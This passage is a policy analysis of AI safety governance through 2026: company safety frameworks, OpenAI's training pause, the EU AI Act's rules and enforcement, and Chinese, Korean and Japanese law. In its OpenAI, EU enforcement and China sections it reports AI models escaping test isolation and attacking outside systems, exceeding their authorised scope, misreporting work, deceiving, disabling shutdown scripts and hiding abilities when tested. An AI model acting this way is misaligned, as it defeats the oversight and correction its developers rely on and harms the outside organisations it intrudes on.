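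Outsiders can judge that only with access to the company. In November 2026 OpenAI announced a first round of what it calls embedded assessments, by METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes assessors who work on site, talk to employees, declare conflicts of interest and publish what they find. This provides much better evidence than a search of company websites, but OpenAI invited the assessors, and no commitment obliges its competitors to invite any.

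### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic published the first framework of this type, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It defined levels of capability and the safeguards each required. The company also committed to pausing development if it could not provide those safeguards in time, as Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*.

In February 2026 Anthropic removed that commitment. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) contains recommendations for the whole industry, a roadmap of the company's safety work, and published risk reports that can be reviewed externally. TIME reported that Anthropic would still delay development if it believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. By July the policy had reached version 3.4.

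Anthropic gave two reasons, competition and the lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*. One executive told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The argument is that if the most careful company stops and the others don't, less careful companies will build the same dangerous models.

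That argument is reasonable, but it was just as reasonable in 2023, when Anthropic already had competitors and no regulator. OpenAI had added a similar exception to its framework in April 2025. OpenAI may relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided it says so publicly and judges that relaxing them won't meaningfully raise the overall risk.

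*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a first-person post on the Effective Altruism Forum defending Anthropic's change, asks critics to judge revisions on their merits. It argues that it should be "hard to change good policies for bad reasons" and easy to fix ones that don't work. Its author would have pushed for a far less ambitious first version if they had seen later changes the way critics do. The warning that punishing every revision will produce timid promises is fair, but the post also concedes that the original promise was less firm than it looked, which is a problem for any minister who had counted on it.

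The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many people who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments. Anthropic changed its policy openly and kept much of the testing and reporting, so it goes too far to conclude, as some do, that no laboratory's safety promises are worth anything. But the promise it deleted would have been the hardest to keep, and a commitment that lapses when competitors speed up is weakest when governments most need its protection.

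### OpenAI pauses training and shelves a model

Six months later, OpenAI slowed down while its competitors carried on. Its models had broken out of their isolated environment during an internal test of their hacking ability, with some safeguards switched off. They compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although nobody had told them to attack it.

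OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. It said its largest planned run was still on hold and that it would now require stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. It estimated that its new monitoring required roughly a fifth as much computation as the work being monitored.

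On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, an update due in ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said in a statement that the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation" (Prokerala, *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests*, 2026). Jain also criticised how the model reported its work to users. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, adds that OpenAI saw what it considered high levels of deception.

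This is the best evidence so far that a company's own safety standard can stop a flagship release, but it is weaker evidence that promises to governments work. The White House commitments cover testing and reporting but don't mention holding a model back. The Seoul promise applies to severe risks above a company's thresholds, and OpenAI did not say this model had crossed one. The standard the model failed was closer to the alignment requirement OpenAI had announced six weeks earlier.

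The decision was also easier than some future ones will be. Customers don't want an agent that exceeds its instructions and then misdescribes what it did, so the decision served both safety and sales. It would be harder to make the same decision about a model that pleases its users but endangers everyone else. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, and wrote that month in *Managing frontier AI risk* that its stricter requirements were slowing releases.

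### Rehearsals for law, or a way to put it off

On one view, these pledges let companies and officials try out rules before a legislature makes them compulsory. The White House presented its list that way, and the content did carry over into later rules. Biden's order required reports on several practices the companies had promised three months earlier, such as red-teaming and securing their model weights. Several American states and the European Union have since put versions of the safety framework into law or into an official code. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to show how its practices matched the Californian and European requirements. A company that has run a procedure for two years can adapt it to a statute fairly easily, and legislators can copy existing procedures.

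The opposite view is that a pledge gives ministers something to announce in place of a law. The British ministry's answer about Seoul supports this view, because the question was directly about mandatory rules. The American record also supports it. Trump withdrew Biden's reporting rule in January 2025, but the companies' promises stayed nominally in force because nothing had replaced them, so companies had to do only what they had offered to do.

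The first view explains the content of later laws well, but the second better explains why Washington and London had so few. Pledges were probably not the main cause of the delay. British ministers had decided against new rules before Seoul, mostly to protect economic growth, and might have waited just as long without any pledges to cite.

By 2026 the companies were asking for rules. Anthropic blamed its retreat partly on the lack of them. On the day it shelved its model, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that structured safety documentation "should be required" before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. In October, its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* urged governments to enact safety and security requirements. These requests may be both sincere and self-interested, because a company that has already paid for safeguards gains from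 a law that makes its competitors pay too. OpenAI also wants transparency rules to be "harmonized", which could mean a strict standard everywhere or a single mild one in place of several tougher state laws.

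## 2021 to 2026: the European Union's AI Act

The AI Act is a European Union law that applies directly in all 27 member states. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, and the European Parliament and national governments adopted it in June 2024. It bans a few practices, such as some forms of social scoring, and sets detailed requirements for "high-risk" systems, for example software that helps decide who gets a job, a loan or asylum. Companies must also tell people when they are dealing with a chatbot or looking at a deepfake. The Act sets no new requirements for most other AI systems.

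Legislators added a chapter on general-purpose models during the negotiations. Companies already have to obey that chapter, and the Commission has been able to fine them for breaking it since August 2026. The high-risk rules, the core of the original proposal, won't apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

### From seven requirements to articles

The Commission acknowledged in its 2021 proposal that it had derived the high-risk rules from the expert group's 2019 ethics guidelines, which more than 350 organisations had tried out. The preamble to the final law, the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *EU AI Act* (2024), lists all seven of the group's requirements. Ritchie and colleagues recount that an EU plan had already called for an "ethical and regulatory framework" in 2018, before the guidelines appeared. This half of the Act therefore drew heavily on the ethics debate and very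 little on the extinction warnings of 2023.

| 2019 requirement | Main articles | Duty for high-risk systems | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | 14, 26 | Design the system so that people can oversee it, and assign trained people to do so | Little |
| Technical robustness and safety | 9, 15 | Manage risks throughout the system's life, and resist faults and attacks | Little |
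| Privacy and data governance | 10 | Use relevant, representative data | Privacy, which stays with data-protection law |
| Transparency | 11–13, 86 | Keep records, write instructions, explain certain decisions to the people affected | A general right to an explanation |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | 10, 16, 27 | Check data for bias, and make systems accessible to people with disabilities | A duty to reach fair outcomes |
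| Societal and environmental well-being | 95 | None | Nearly everything, since the codes on it are voluntary |
| Accountability | 17, 43, 72, 73 | Run a quality-management system, certify the product, report serious incidents | Outside audits of most systems, and compensation |

The Act weakened the environmental requirement the most. Companies selling high-risk software do not have to limit its energy use, although developers of general-purpose models must document how much energy their models use. The Act also made the fairness requirement narrower and easier to check. Developers must look for bias in their data, but only some users, mainly public bodies, banks and insurers, must assess how a system could affect people's rights before using it.

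Accountability is also weaker than the group intended. For most uses on the high-risk list, the developer certifies its own system. The Commission had proposed a separate directive to make it easier to sue over harm from AI, but announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal.

The largest cut is in scope, from all AI in the guidelines to only high-risk systems in these articles. A developer whose product falls in a listed area can still avoid most of the duties by concluding that the product poses no significant risk, but must then document that conclusion and register the system in a public database.

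### Human oversight, from guideline to fine

The 2019 guidelines described three ways for people to stay in charge of a system. A person could approve each decision, monitor the system and step in when necessary, or control its overall use, including whether to use it at all. The guidelines called for more testing of systems with less oversight. Companies could choose any of these arrangements or none.

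Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. For example, a company that sells software for ranking job applicants must make sure that a recruiter can understand the software's limits, interpret a ranking correctly, override it, and stop the system. The recruiter must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the habit of trusting a machine's answer too much. Article 26 requires the employer to assign oversight to someone with the training and authority to do it.

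That is far more precise than the guideline, but "effectively" is still vague. A recruiter with 400 applications to review in one afternoon may accept every ranking, even with an override button on the screen. The Act relies on technical standards to settle such details. In 2023 the Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write standards for the high-risk rules by April 2025, but they missed the deadline. Once the Commission publishes a reference to a finished standard in the EU's Official Journal, regulators will presume that a company following the standard complies with the law.

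A developer that breaches these duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide yearly sales, whichever is higher (for small firms, whichever is lower). National authorities will enforce the rule, so it passes all four tests of a binding requirement, but it doesn't apply yet.

### How the Act came to cover general-purpose models

The 2021 proposal sorted systems by their intended purpose, which suits software for ranking job applicants but not a model that can write a poem, a contract or a computer virus. In November 2021 Slovenia, which was chairing the governments' talks, proposed to leave out general-purpose systems unless someone gave them a high-risk use. France took over the chair in 2022 and moved the text toward covering general-purpose systems. By December the governments had agreed to apply some of the high-risk requirements to them and to work out the details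 later.

The Future of Life Institute had pressed for such coverage since 2021. OpenAI lobbied against treating its models as high-risk by default, arguing in 2022 that GPT-3 was not a high-risk system in itself. The governments began discussing the subject well before the release of ChatGPT made it far more urgent.

In April 2023, two groups that often disagree asked for much the same thing. Twelve members of the European Parliament, including both lead negotiators on the Act, replied to the institute's pause letter that they shared some of its concerns but found parts of it alarmist. They promised rules made specifically for foundation models. That week, Timnit Gebru and other critics of AI's present harms published a joint brief urging the EU not to exempt general-purpose AI. Parliament's June 2023 position would have required developers of all foundation models to reduce foreseeable risks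 to health, safety, rights, the environment and democracy.

The governments of France, Germany and Italy resisted in November, when the negotiations were almost over. In a joint paper they proposed what they called mandatory self-regulation, in which companies would follow codes of conduct and publish information about their models, with no penalties at first. They argued that the risk lay in how people use AI and not in the technology, as the British government had argued in 2022. They also had companies to protect, such as Mistral in Paris and Aleph Alpha in Heidelberg, which were trying to compete with American laboratories. One of Mistral's advisers was Cédric O, a former French digital minister.

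The negotiators reached a deal on 8 December 2023, after about three days of talks. All developers of general-purpose models would have to document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data, with lighter rules for open-source models. Only models with "systemic risk" would face safety duties. Parliament got binding law, and the three governments got a threshold for systemic risk so high that only GPT-4 and perhaps one or two other models met it, none of them known to be European. Eleven weeks later Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft, and several members of Parliament asked whether the French government had really been protecting European independence.

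### Evidence that the warnings shaped the text

The parliamentarians' letter is good evidence that the pause letter influenced the negotiators, because they cited it and then promised a specific change. It doesn't show that the change depended on the pause letter, since governments had already agreed to regulate these systems in some form.

A second link is wording borrowed from the Bletchley Declaration, which governments had signed five weeks before the deal. Recital 110, in the Act's preamble, lists risks that general-purpose models could pose, including the declaration's "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". The recital also mentions models that copy themselves or train other models. In 2019 the expert group had reduced its discussion of this subject to a footnote.

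A recital creates no duty by itself, but this one helps to show which risks the legislators meant in Article 55, which requires developers to assess and reduce systemic risks. When the Commission prepared to enforce the rules, it included "loss of control" in its list of systemic risks, according to *EU unveils global AI watchdog team as landmark AI Act takes effect* (2026). The list also covers threats to fundamental rights, as critics of present harms had wanted.

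The strongest evidence is that people who had given the warnings helped write the detailed safety rules. The Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, chose independent experts to lead the drafting of a code of practice for the new chapter. They included Yoshua Bengio, who had signed both of the 2023 warnings, and Markus Anderljung, who was lead author on that year's proposal to regulate frontier models.

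### Counting training computation

The Act presumes systemic risk when a model's training passes 10<sup>25</sup> operations. A developer can estimate the number of operations from the size of the model and the amount of training data. For each token (a word or part of a word), training uses about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. The total is therefore roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens.

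Meta's Llama 3.1, released in July 2024, has 405 billion parameters in its largest version, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10<sup>11</sup>) × (1.56 × 10<sup>13</sup>) ≈ 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup>

That is nearly four times the European threshold but well below the 10<sup>26</sup> in Biden's 2023 order. The model's developer would therefore have had safety duties in Europe but no reporting duty in the United States.

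Developers can also estimate the number of operations from hardware use. Meta reported 30.84 million hours of chip time, on chips that can perform at most 989 trillion operations per second. If the chips ran at 40 percent of that speed, they performed about 4.4 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations in total. The two methods differ by about 16 percent, which matters only for a model close to the threshold.

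The larger problem is that a fixed threshold becomes outdated. If the computation used to train the leading models grows fourfold a year, as it was when the negotiators chose the threshold, those models will use 64 times as much after three years. A threshold meant for the most advanced models will then also cover ordinary ones.

The compute threshold can also miss capable models. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which performed close to OpenAI's best public reasoning model at the time. DeepSeek built R1 on a model that uses only 37 billion of its parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The formula for training compute gives 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations for that model, a third of the European threshold. Developers can also train a small model on a large one's answers, or let a model reason for longer when someone uses it, which doesn't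 count as training.

The legislators anticipated some of this and let the Commission change the threshold without a new law. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk if its abilities or reach are comparable to those of models above it. A company whose model is above the threshold can try to show that the model poses no systemic risk. All of these options require a regulator to judge what a model can do, which the threshold was supposed to make unnecessary.

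### What the most capable models' developers must do

Article 55 sets four duties for developers of models with systemic risk:

- evaluate the model, including by attacking it to find weaknesses;
- assess and reduce systemic risks that stem from its development, release or use;
- record serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay;
- protect the model and the computers that hold it against theft and attack.

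These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but developers of models that were on the market before then have until August 2027 to comply. The article is only a few lines long, and the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, supplies the detail. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, the last of which is meant only for developers of systemic-risk models.

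A company that signs the safety chapter commits to writing a safety framework much like the ones promised at Seoul. It must examine at least four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Before releasing a model, it must send the AI Office a report with its test results and its reasons for thinking the model safe enough. In most cases it must also have outside evaluators test the model.

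The code also sets deadlines for reporting incidents, which the Act lacks. A signatory has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five to report a serious cybersecurity breach (including a model copying its own weights elsewhere), and ten to report a death. As under the Seoul commitments, each company decides what level of risk is acceptable, but under the code a regulator sees the reasoning and can reject it.

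By August 2025 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI had signed the whole code, along with about twenty other companies. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act.

Meta must still comply with the law despite refusing to sign. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* points out that a company that doesn't sign must comply in some other way. Signing doesn't guarantee compliance, since the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) describes such codes as having "limited legal effect" and states that they give no presumption of conformity. Signatories mainly gain a known way to satisfy the AI Office, and the Commission must take their commitments into account when setting fines.

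### Enforcement since August 2026

On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to evaluate models, restrict access to them, and fine developers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). It can also order a company to hand over information. A Commission spokesman quoted in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) said that in extreme cases it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models".

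It first used these powers on 24 August, when the AI Office sent formal requests for information. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reports that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received them. The questions covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Developers of models with systemic risk got extra questions about Article 55.

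The most serious cases concern OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July, and an Anthropic model reached the internet during testing and gained access to three outside organisations. Both companies voluntarily gave documents to the AI Office. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026), drawing on Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), reports that the office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. In November the Commission asked for more information, including how many incidents there had been and whether new models were becoming harder to monitor, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

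On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. The Commission said only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). As of 6 December 2026 it had not announced a fine or recall under these powers.

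The investigations could fail on a point of law. The Act exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, and both incidents happened during tests. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents might still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. Article 55 gives that argument some support because it covers risks that stem from a model's development. The argument would be weaker for a prototype that the company never released. If the exemption applies, the EU's loss-of-control rules would not cover some of the most dangerous periods, when developers test a model's abilities with safeguards switched off.

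The other doubt is whether the AI Office has the capacity to enforce the Act. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* (Pisonero Hernández) puts the number working on safety across the office at 40. They can consult a scientific panel of 60 outside experts, described in *European Commission sets up independent experts to support application of EU rules* (Agence Europe).

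That team may be large enough to read 30 sets of answers, but it is small for checking them against models that cost billions to build. Three campaign groups, joined by Stuart Russell and two members of the European Parliament, made this complaint in an open letter that Uuk summarises. They pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves, and asked the EU to develop the ability to verify those declarations.

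### What the Digital Omnibus delayed and added

The Digital Omnibus on AI, in force since 27 July 2026, amends the AI Act. The Commission proposed it in November 2025, when European leaders were worried about falling behind the United States and China and wanted to reduce the burden on business.

| Rule | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses, such as hiring, credit and policing | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
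| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content, for systems already on sale | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |

The delay affected the rules that came from the ethics guidelines but not the duties for general-purpose models, which include the rules against loss of control.

Legislators also weakened the requirement that companies ensure their staff who work with AI understand it sufficiently. Companies now need only take measures to support that understanding. Small and medium-sized firms can use a simpler quality-management system. The AI Office gained exclusive power over most AI systems that companies build on their own general-purpose models, which should spare those companies from dealing with 27 national regulators.

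The main addition is a ban on AI that makes realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The European Commission announced that the ban applied from 2 December 2026. It covers systems made for this purpose, and general image generators if such images are a foreseeable result and the developer has no reasonable safeguards. The ban is a good example of Kingdon's policy window, because legislators were already considering a bill to amend the Act when users of xAI's chatbot Grok produced large numbers of sexualised images of real people early in 2026.

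Legislators justified the delay on the grounds that the standards were late, as were many of the national authorities that would enforce the rules. Without standards, a small company would have to guess what "effectively overseen" means and could pay twice, once to comply with its guess and again when the standard arrived. This is a strong argument for waiting for the standards. The Commission had proposed linking the dates to the standards, with December 2027 and August 2028 as the latest possible dates. Legislators instead made those dates fixed, which gives companies certainty but keeps the duties on hold even if the standards are ready sooner.

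Digital-rights groups opposed the package because people turned down for jobs or benefits would wait longer for the Act's protections. Discrimination and data-protection law still applies to them, but it doesn't require an employer to appoint someone with the authority to overrule the software. The delay also puts companies that prepared on time at a disadvantage, since their slower competitors can postpone the same costs.

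A grace period makes the new dates more important. A company that lawfully sells one unit of a high-risk system before the deadline can generally keep selling the same design without meeting the new requirements, until it makes a significant change. A developer of hiring software therefore has a reason to launch in November 2027 and then change its product as little as possible.

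## 2017 to 2026: China, South Korea and Japan

China's binding rules on generative AI took effect in August 2023, a year before the EU's AI Act entered into force. They mainly control what a chatbot may tell the public. Chinese officials have also written at length about AI escaping human control, though nearly always in non-binding documents. South Korea has passed a general AI law with small fines, and Japan has passed one with no fines.

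### China's development plan and ethical norms

In July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, published a plan to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Most of the plan is industrial policy, but the State Council also wanted a first set of AI laws and ethical norms by 2025, and wanted AI to develop in a safe and controllable way.

A committee advising China's science ministry issued the country's ethical norms for AI in September 2021. One of the six basic norms, controllability, lets people refuse an AI service, leave it whenever they like and stop the system at any time, so that AI always remains under human control. This was plainer than the OECD principles of the time, but the committee appointed nobody to check compliance and set no penalty for violations.

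### What a provider must do before a public launch

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates the internet, issued the binding rules with other ministries. Since March 2022, platforms have had to let users switch off personalised recommendations. Since January 2023, companies have had to label synthetic media that could mislead people. The generative AI rules took effect in August 2023.

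They cover services offered to the public in mainland China. If a service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, as almost any chatbot could, the provider must complete a security assessment and file with the CAC before launch. A national standard, in force since November 2025, sets out the tests:

1. *Check the training data.* Staff read at least 4,000 randomly chosen items, and 96 percent must be acceptable. The provider may not use a source if more than 5 percent of its content is illegal or harmful.
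2. *Test the answers.* The provider keeps a bank of at least 2,000 questions. It puts at least 1,000 of them to the model, and 90 percent of the answers must be acceptable.
3. *Test the refusals.* The model must refuse at least 95 percent of the questions it ought to refuse. It may refuse no more than 5 percent of a separate set that it ought to answer, which includes questions on China's political system and history, so a provider can't pass by blocking every sensitive subject.
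4. *File.* The provider sends the results to the CAC's provincial office, which usually tries out the model itself before the national office decides.

The last step is officially a filing, but in practice it works as an approval. By the end of March 2025, 346 services had completed it. A provider that breaks the rules risks penalties under China's cybersecurity and data laws, and regulators can suspend its service.

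This is close to the top of the ladder of instruments. But the 31 risks listed in the standard concern content that violates "core socialist values", discrimination, unfair business practices, violations of personal rights, and unreliable answers in sensitive fields such as medicine. A 2024 forerunner advised providers to be careful with AI that might deceive people or copy itself, but it included no test for either.

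### Loss of control in Chinese policy

China signed the Bletchley Declaration in November 2023. In July 2024 the Communist Party's Central Committee resolved to create a system for supervising AI safety. Two months later TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity, published an AI Safety Governance Framework under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) describes the framework's worst case, in which future AI might obtain outside resources, replicate itself, become self-aware and compete with people for control. In the 2025 version, TC260 added that this might follow a sudden leap in intelligence, and made preventing loss of control one of the framework's principles. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* explains that the new version also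 introduced five levels of risk, the highest being "extremely serious".

TC260 published the third version, *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), on 14 September 2026. The committee no longer treats loss of control as only a forecast. It describes models that altered or disabled a script meant to shut them down, models that hid their abilities once they noticed a test, and models that broke out of isolation to improve their scores and entered real outside systems. It also warns that AI has begun to speed up its own improvement and people may not be able to predict or control where this leads.

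Companies don't have to follow the framework. Wen Yuheng, a law scholar interviewed in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), calls it a benchmark that regulators may use when overseeing AI products. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, wrote that the previous version could preview technical standards and possibly regulations. This is reasonable to expect because the committee that wrote the framework also writes the standards that providers in China must meet.

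China's closest equivalent to an AI statute is an amendment to its Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January 2026. The amendment's AI clause commits the state to supporting AI research, improving ethical norms, and strengthening risk monitoring and safety supervision. Officials can cite the clause when they write new rules, but it gives developers no new duties.

China's leader, Xi Jinping, told the Politburo in April 2025 that AI brought unprecedented risks as well as opportunities. In July 2026, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, he said that AI should "always remain under human control".

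### How well the scientists' influence is documented

Several senior Chinese scientists have given the same warnings as their Western colleagues. In October 2023 Andrew Yao, who won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, co-wrote a paper with Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton warning that people could irreversibly lose control of AI. Zhang Ya-Qin and Xue Lan of Tsinghua University were also co-authors.

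Xue had chaired the committee that wrote the 2021 norms, and Zeng Yi, who later signed the extinction statement, was a member. The committee's clause about AI always remaining under human control now appears in Framework 3.0 with the same Chinese wording. So at least one clause in current policy came from a group that included people worried about catastrophe. That worry may not be why the committee included it, since the State Council had already asked for controllable AI in 2017.

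Stronger evidence came in March 2026, when TC260 set up a working group on AI safety and made Zhou Bowen its chair. Zhou directs Shanghai AI Lab, a state-backed laboratory that had already published its own framework for severe risks. At the group's first meeting he called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance", according to AI Safety in China, a newsletter from the Beijing organisation Concordia AI. Zhou may well have influenced the third framework, but the first two came out before his appointment.

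Access to the top leadership is harder to interpret. Xi's warm public letter to Yao in June 2024 confirms Yao's standing, but the published text is about training scientists and doesn't mention the dangers of AI. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* argues that many academic discussions of AI governance have had limited influence on policymaking and that the CAC has been slow to issue new binding law.

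Incidents probably mattered at least as much as individual scientists. TC260 attributes its examples to industry reports without naming a company, but the break-in it describes closely matches the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models in July 2026, two months before publication. The scientists' influence on voluntary texts is fairly well documented, but there is little sign that they influenced the binding rules on public chatbots.

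### Company promises and the rules of 2026

In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei, signed safety commitments organised by an industry alliance. They promised to test their models, protect their data and be more open about their work. A slightly expanded version followed in July 2025, without DeepSeek. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reports that none of the Chinese companies that signed the Seoul commitments had fulfilled them by then. In February 2026, thirteen companies made further promises about AI agents.

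In August 2026 Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, delayed publishing the weights of its model GLM-5.3 and restricted its hacking features to approved security partners. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, quoted in eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese laboratory had publicly cited safety as the reason for such a delay. Chinese models can pose dangers as American ones do; also in August, Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot, got around the restrictions of a test environment from Britain's AI Security Institute.

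China adopted two binding rules in April 2026, both described in AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*. One regulates AI companions and bars companies from offering virtual partners or family members to children. The other requires universities, research institutes and companies to set up ethics committees that review AI projects before they go ahead, with a second review by experts for certain high-risk projects. The second rule could be important because it covers research, which the generative AI rules do not. Its effect will depend on standards not yet issued and on whether committees are willing to stop their own companies' most valuable projects.

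In May the CAC and other agencies issued guidelines on AI agents. The agencies want developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour, and they want users to keep the final say over an agent's decisions.

None of this is a dedicated law on frontier models, and as of 6 December China had not adopted a general AI law either. Scholars have drafted three general AI laws, one of which would require developers to guard against catastrophes from loss of control. In April, two articles in state media argued against passing a general law now, saying it would be too rigid for a fast-changing technology. In November, officials said they were preparing legislation and safety standards covering AI from development to deployment, according to AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026). That summary of press reports found no timetable.

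### Safety policy or political control

Lee (2026) argues in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* that American politicians weigh speed against safety, while China's leaders weigh it against the Party's control of information and social order. Her main evidence is a September essay by Chen Yixin, the minister of state security. Chen listed six kinds of AI risk, starting with risks to political security, such as a fake video of a senior leader that sets off unrest. He proposed stronger Party leadership and more domestic technology. Rao (2026) reports in *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* that Beijing dismissed the idea of slowing AI development.

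Lee responds to Xi's calls for human control by asking "whose control?" She notes that *anquan*, the Chinese word used in all these documents, means both safety and security. Her employer, the Special Competitive Studies Project, is an American group that grew out of the NSCAI and wants the United States to win the technology race, but others have reached similar conclusions. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* found that Chinese regulators were still concentrating on content rules and that the leading laboratories generally treated safety as a matter of compliance. *Local detours on a narrow path*, an essay on how AI treaties might fail, casts doubt on the independence of Chinese regulators, citing the securities regulator's decision to block Ant Group's share sale in 2020 after a nudge from central authorities, whom Ant's founder had criticised.

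Even Framework 3.0 is partly political. TC260 names innovation as the first priority, and its list of AI safety risks includes other countries' export controls on chips and software.

There is also a good case that the safety work is real. Censorship doesn't require research on models that evade shutdown, and TC260 has expanded its treatment of the subject each year. In February 2026 CAICT, a think tank under the industry ministry, added deception and loss of control to the benchmark it uses to test companies' models. But the tests it announced for the first half of the year covered only some of the new risks, and companies take part voluntarily. AI Safety in China reports that a major state-affiliated think tank ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority because it thought the danger unlikely in the near term.

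Both views are partly right, because they draw on different documents. The rules with penalties mostly protect political order and consumers, while most of the work on catastrophic risks is voluntary. If China's leaders decide to change this, the CAC could revise a standard to require tests for dangerous abilities. Providers already submit test results before launch, so it would not need to build a new system or wait for a new law.

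### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024, and it took effect on 22 January 2026. Much of it promotes the industry, with support for data centres, training and start-ups. Its duties fall into three groups:

- Companies must tell users when a service relies on generative AI, and must label the output, with clear notice of realistic fakes.
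- Providers of "high-impact" AI, used for example in hiring, lending, health care or nuclear plants, must manage risks, arrange human oversight and be able to explain results.
- Developers of the largest models must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life, maintain a system for responding to accidents, and report the results to the science ministry.

The last group resembles European and Californian rules. Its compute threshold is 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the same as California's, and the government added further conditions. When the Act took effect, the ministry said no model yet met all the conditions.

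The fines are very low, at most 30 million won (about $20,000). A company can be fined for failing to notify users, for disobeying a ministry order, or, if it is a large foreign company, for not appointing a Korean representative. A developer that neglects its safety duties can therefore be fined only if it refuses a ministry order to comply. The government also promised not to impose fines for at least the first year, so that companies could adjust. For a company that spends billions on a model, the order and the bad publicity would matter more than the fine.

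The government had co-hosted the Seoul summit seven months before the vote, which may help explain the article on large models. The warnings can't explain the whole Act, because Korean legislators had been proposing AI bills since 2020.

### Japan's promotion act

Japan's parliament passed its AI promotion act in May 2025, mainly because the country was behind others in using and investing in AI. The act created an AI headquarters, led by the prime minister and including every minister, to write a national plan. The risks legislators named included crime, leaks of personal data and copyright infringement, which are all familiar from debates about present harms.

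Companies "must" cooperate with the government's measures, but the act sets no penalty for refusing. The government can investigate cases in which AI has violated people's rights, then give guidance and advice. Ministers have said they could also publish the names of companies responsible for serious abuses. In January 2026, in an early use of this approach, they asked X to stop its chatbot Grok from producing sexualised images of real people.

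Publicity may work better in Japan than a foreigner would expect, because companies there habitually treat a ministry's guidance as an order. It is less likely to work on a company with no Japanese offices and few Japanese customers.

### Who has to obey

| | China, generative AI rules | China, Framework 3.0 | South Korea, AI Basic Act | Japan, promotion act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whom does it bind? | Providers of public services | Nobody | AI companies, with extra duties for the largest models | AI companies, in general terms |
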